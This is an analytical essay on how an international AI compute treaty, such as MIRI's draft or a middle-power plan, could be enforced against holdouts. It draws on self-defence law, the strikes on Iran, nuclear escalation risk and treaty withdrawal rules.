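Under the middle-power plan, members would act together because their targets could include the United States and China, which can punish smaller countries one at a time. If a superpower could inflict $20 billion of trade losses a year, a country that imposed sanctions alone might suffer all of it, but twenty countries acting together would lose an average of $1 billion each. The superpower could still concentrate the losses on one of them, so the others would have to promise to compensate that country.

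With fixed penalties, the holdout also knows what to expect, and members have less to argue about in a crisis. But a holdout could work just below a red line, and members could still disagree about whether it had crossed one. If every member has to agree on the facts before any of them acts, a single frightened government can delay the response.

MIRI's draft lets a country act alone, which would be quicker than acting jointly, but the country might use AI as an excuse to attack an enemy. The draft therefore forbids protective actions aimed at regime change, territory or resources, and requires the attacker to state what would make it stop. The Executive Council can penalise an action it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. But at first the council would consist only of the United States and China, so either country could be judging its own air strike. The earlier draft had a council of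 15 countries that decided most things by majority vote, which would make such a review more independent.

### Is a training run an armed attack?

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, with two main exceptions. One is action approved by the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. The other is self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

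Both plans rely on self-defence. MIRI's draft argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require members to act before anyone has built superintelligence. The middle-power plan would have members recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

Members can agree among themselves to allow protective actions against a holdout, and under MIRI's draft they promise not to retaliate against each other for taking them. But a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't signed it, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, so a holdout would keep its right to defend itself, and its allies could help.

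Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike on a data centre that takes a year to build would probably fail this test, because members would have plenty of time to deliberate.

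The United States and Britain have defended a looser reading, which also considers how serious and likely the attack is and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. This suits AI better, because members might have no later chance to stop a model that can be copied as soon as its training finishes. But this reading still assumes that somebody intends to attack. A government that trains a model and accidentally loses control of it has not planned to attack anyone, even if the result is worse than a war.

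A holdout with 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Members could not realistically detect the run, give a warning and attack in that time, so they would have to strike the data centre before the run began. Such a strike looks more like Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes the problem worse by assuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the main limit allows, so a country that repeated that work could count as a threat to humanity under the treaty. Members will need better evidence than a FLOP count if they want other countries to accept a claim of self-defence.

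### What happened after the strikes on Iran

The most recent large test of force against a technology programme was in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this was a case of enforcing a treaty on a member rather than a holdout.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. This set back a programme that Iran had spent decades building. But nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had lost track of it for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous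 quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

A badly timed attack can prevent an inspection. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Seventeen months later the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report seen by Reuters.

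Iran still has a duty to let the inspectors in after the strikes. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation". But the strikes gave Iran a reason to ignore that obligation, since inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose targets.

The first campaign did not end the dispute either. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing its supreme leader, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil tankers, and reportedly attacked targets in many countries across the region. The war was about more than uranium, so these events should not all be counted as consequences of trying to stop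 a nuclear programme.

MIRI cites the sabotage of Iran's programme as a good example of dealing with a dangerous project. On the evidence up to late 2026, force destroyed a lot of equipment but left the world knowing less about what remained. A holdout from a compute agreement would have no treaty inspectors to expel, so members would lose less information by attacking it. But they would also start with less information than the world had about Iran, which had declared its main sites and let inspectors visit them for years.

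### Nuclear weapons, races and mistakes

Iran could not threaten the United States or Israel with nuclear retaliation, but some possible holdouts could. Russia or India might stay outside a coalition led by the United States and China, and under the middle-power plan both superpowers could start outside. Bombing data centres in any of these countries could start a nuclear war.

MIRI argues that superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as a war with a holdout. It expects leaders who believe this to tell holdouts that if they don't accept monitoring, the coalition will do almost anything to stop them, even if they treat it as grounds for war. MIRI hopes a credible threat would rarely have to be carried out.

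Some invented numbers show how much the reply depends on that belief. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war and a 50% chance of stopping a project for good, and suppose nuclear war and uncontrolled AI are equally bad. The strike lowers the total risk only if the project has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is also a 20% chance that the intelligence is wrong and the project doesn't exist, that threshold rises to 12.5%. Many experts put the danger from superintelligence in this range, but not the danger from a single training run. If the strike only delays the project, the threshold is higher still.

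Threatening a holdout can also make it speed up. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a forecast that great powers will attack rivals' AI data centres even without a treaty, because they fear for their own survival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that a country has a strong incentive to race if it expects to succeed before it is attacked. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no clear point at which to strike.

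MIRI distinguishes two ways to deter a holdout from pursuing its own AI project. Members can punish the country for trying, or they can make the project unlikely to succeed, which MIRI calls denial. Denial is the better response, because a country with few chips gains little by hurrying. A country that already has 100,000 chips is harder to deal with, since it might finish before members agree on a response.

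Threats could also push a holdout to hide its projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, suggests early agreements against secret or fortified sites, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, and tracking all AI chips as soon as possible. A holdout wouldn't sign the ban, but members don't need its permission to track the chips they sell. Some chips would still go untracked. MIRI's post on cheating offers a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden worldwide. Even 10,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run within a year if someone brought them together.

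Iraq shows the danger of using force on the basis of bad intelligence. MIRI lists the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for protective actions. UN inspectors left just before it began and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles. A mistake about a data centre would be even easier to make, because satellites can show its size but not what it is computing.

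The ultimatum is partly meant to solve this problem, since members could act if a country refused to let anyone check its chips, without having to prove what the chips were doing. But a government may refuse because the building also holds military secrets, and members could then go to war over a harmless data centre.

A holdout that wanted to avoid this could offer reassurance without joining. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it won't use powerful AI to dominate them, so they are less tempted to start a preventive war. Its suggestions include limits built into hardware and rules on how the government uses its AI systems. A holdout could borrow some of these, for example by letting a neutral country check that its largest cluster only runs finished models. Members would learn less than they would from full inspections, but much more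 than from satellite pictures.

### When a member wants to leave

The best-equipped holdout might be a former member that acquired chips and experts while it belonged to the agreement. Iran again shows the risk. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the nuclear treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November, a senior member of parliament said that several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The treaty requires a country to give three months' notice before it leaves, but doesn't require it to give up its equipment.

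*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making machines and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. After leaving, it remains subject to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence, although it could argue that it no longer consents to them.

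Members can also prepare before any country wants to leave. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap the production of AI chips so that no country builds up a large surplus. It treats sales of chip-making equipment more cautiously than sales of chips, because a country could join, build a factory and withdraw. It also mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a country might then need a decade to rebuild. MIRI decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

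None of these rules would work well against the United States, because no other member could force it to hand over its chips. A smaller country would be easier to deal with, but a large cluster could finish a forbidden run long before the 12 months were up, so members would want its chips switched off on the day the notice arrived. The draft already requires a shutdown whenever inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, and negotiators could extend that rule to every country that gives notice.
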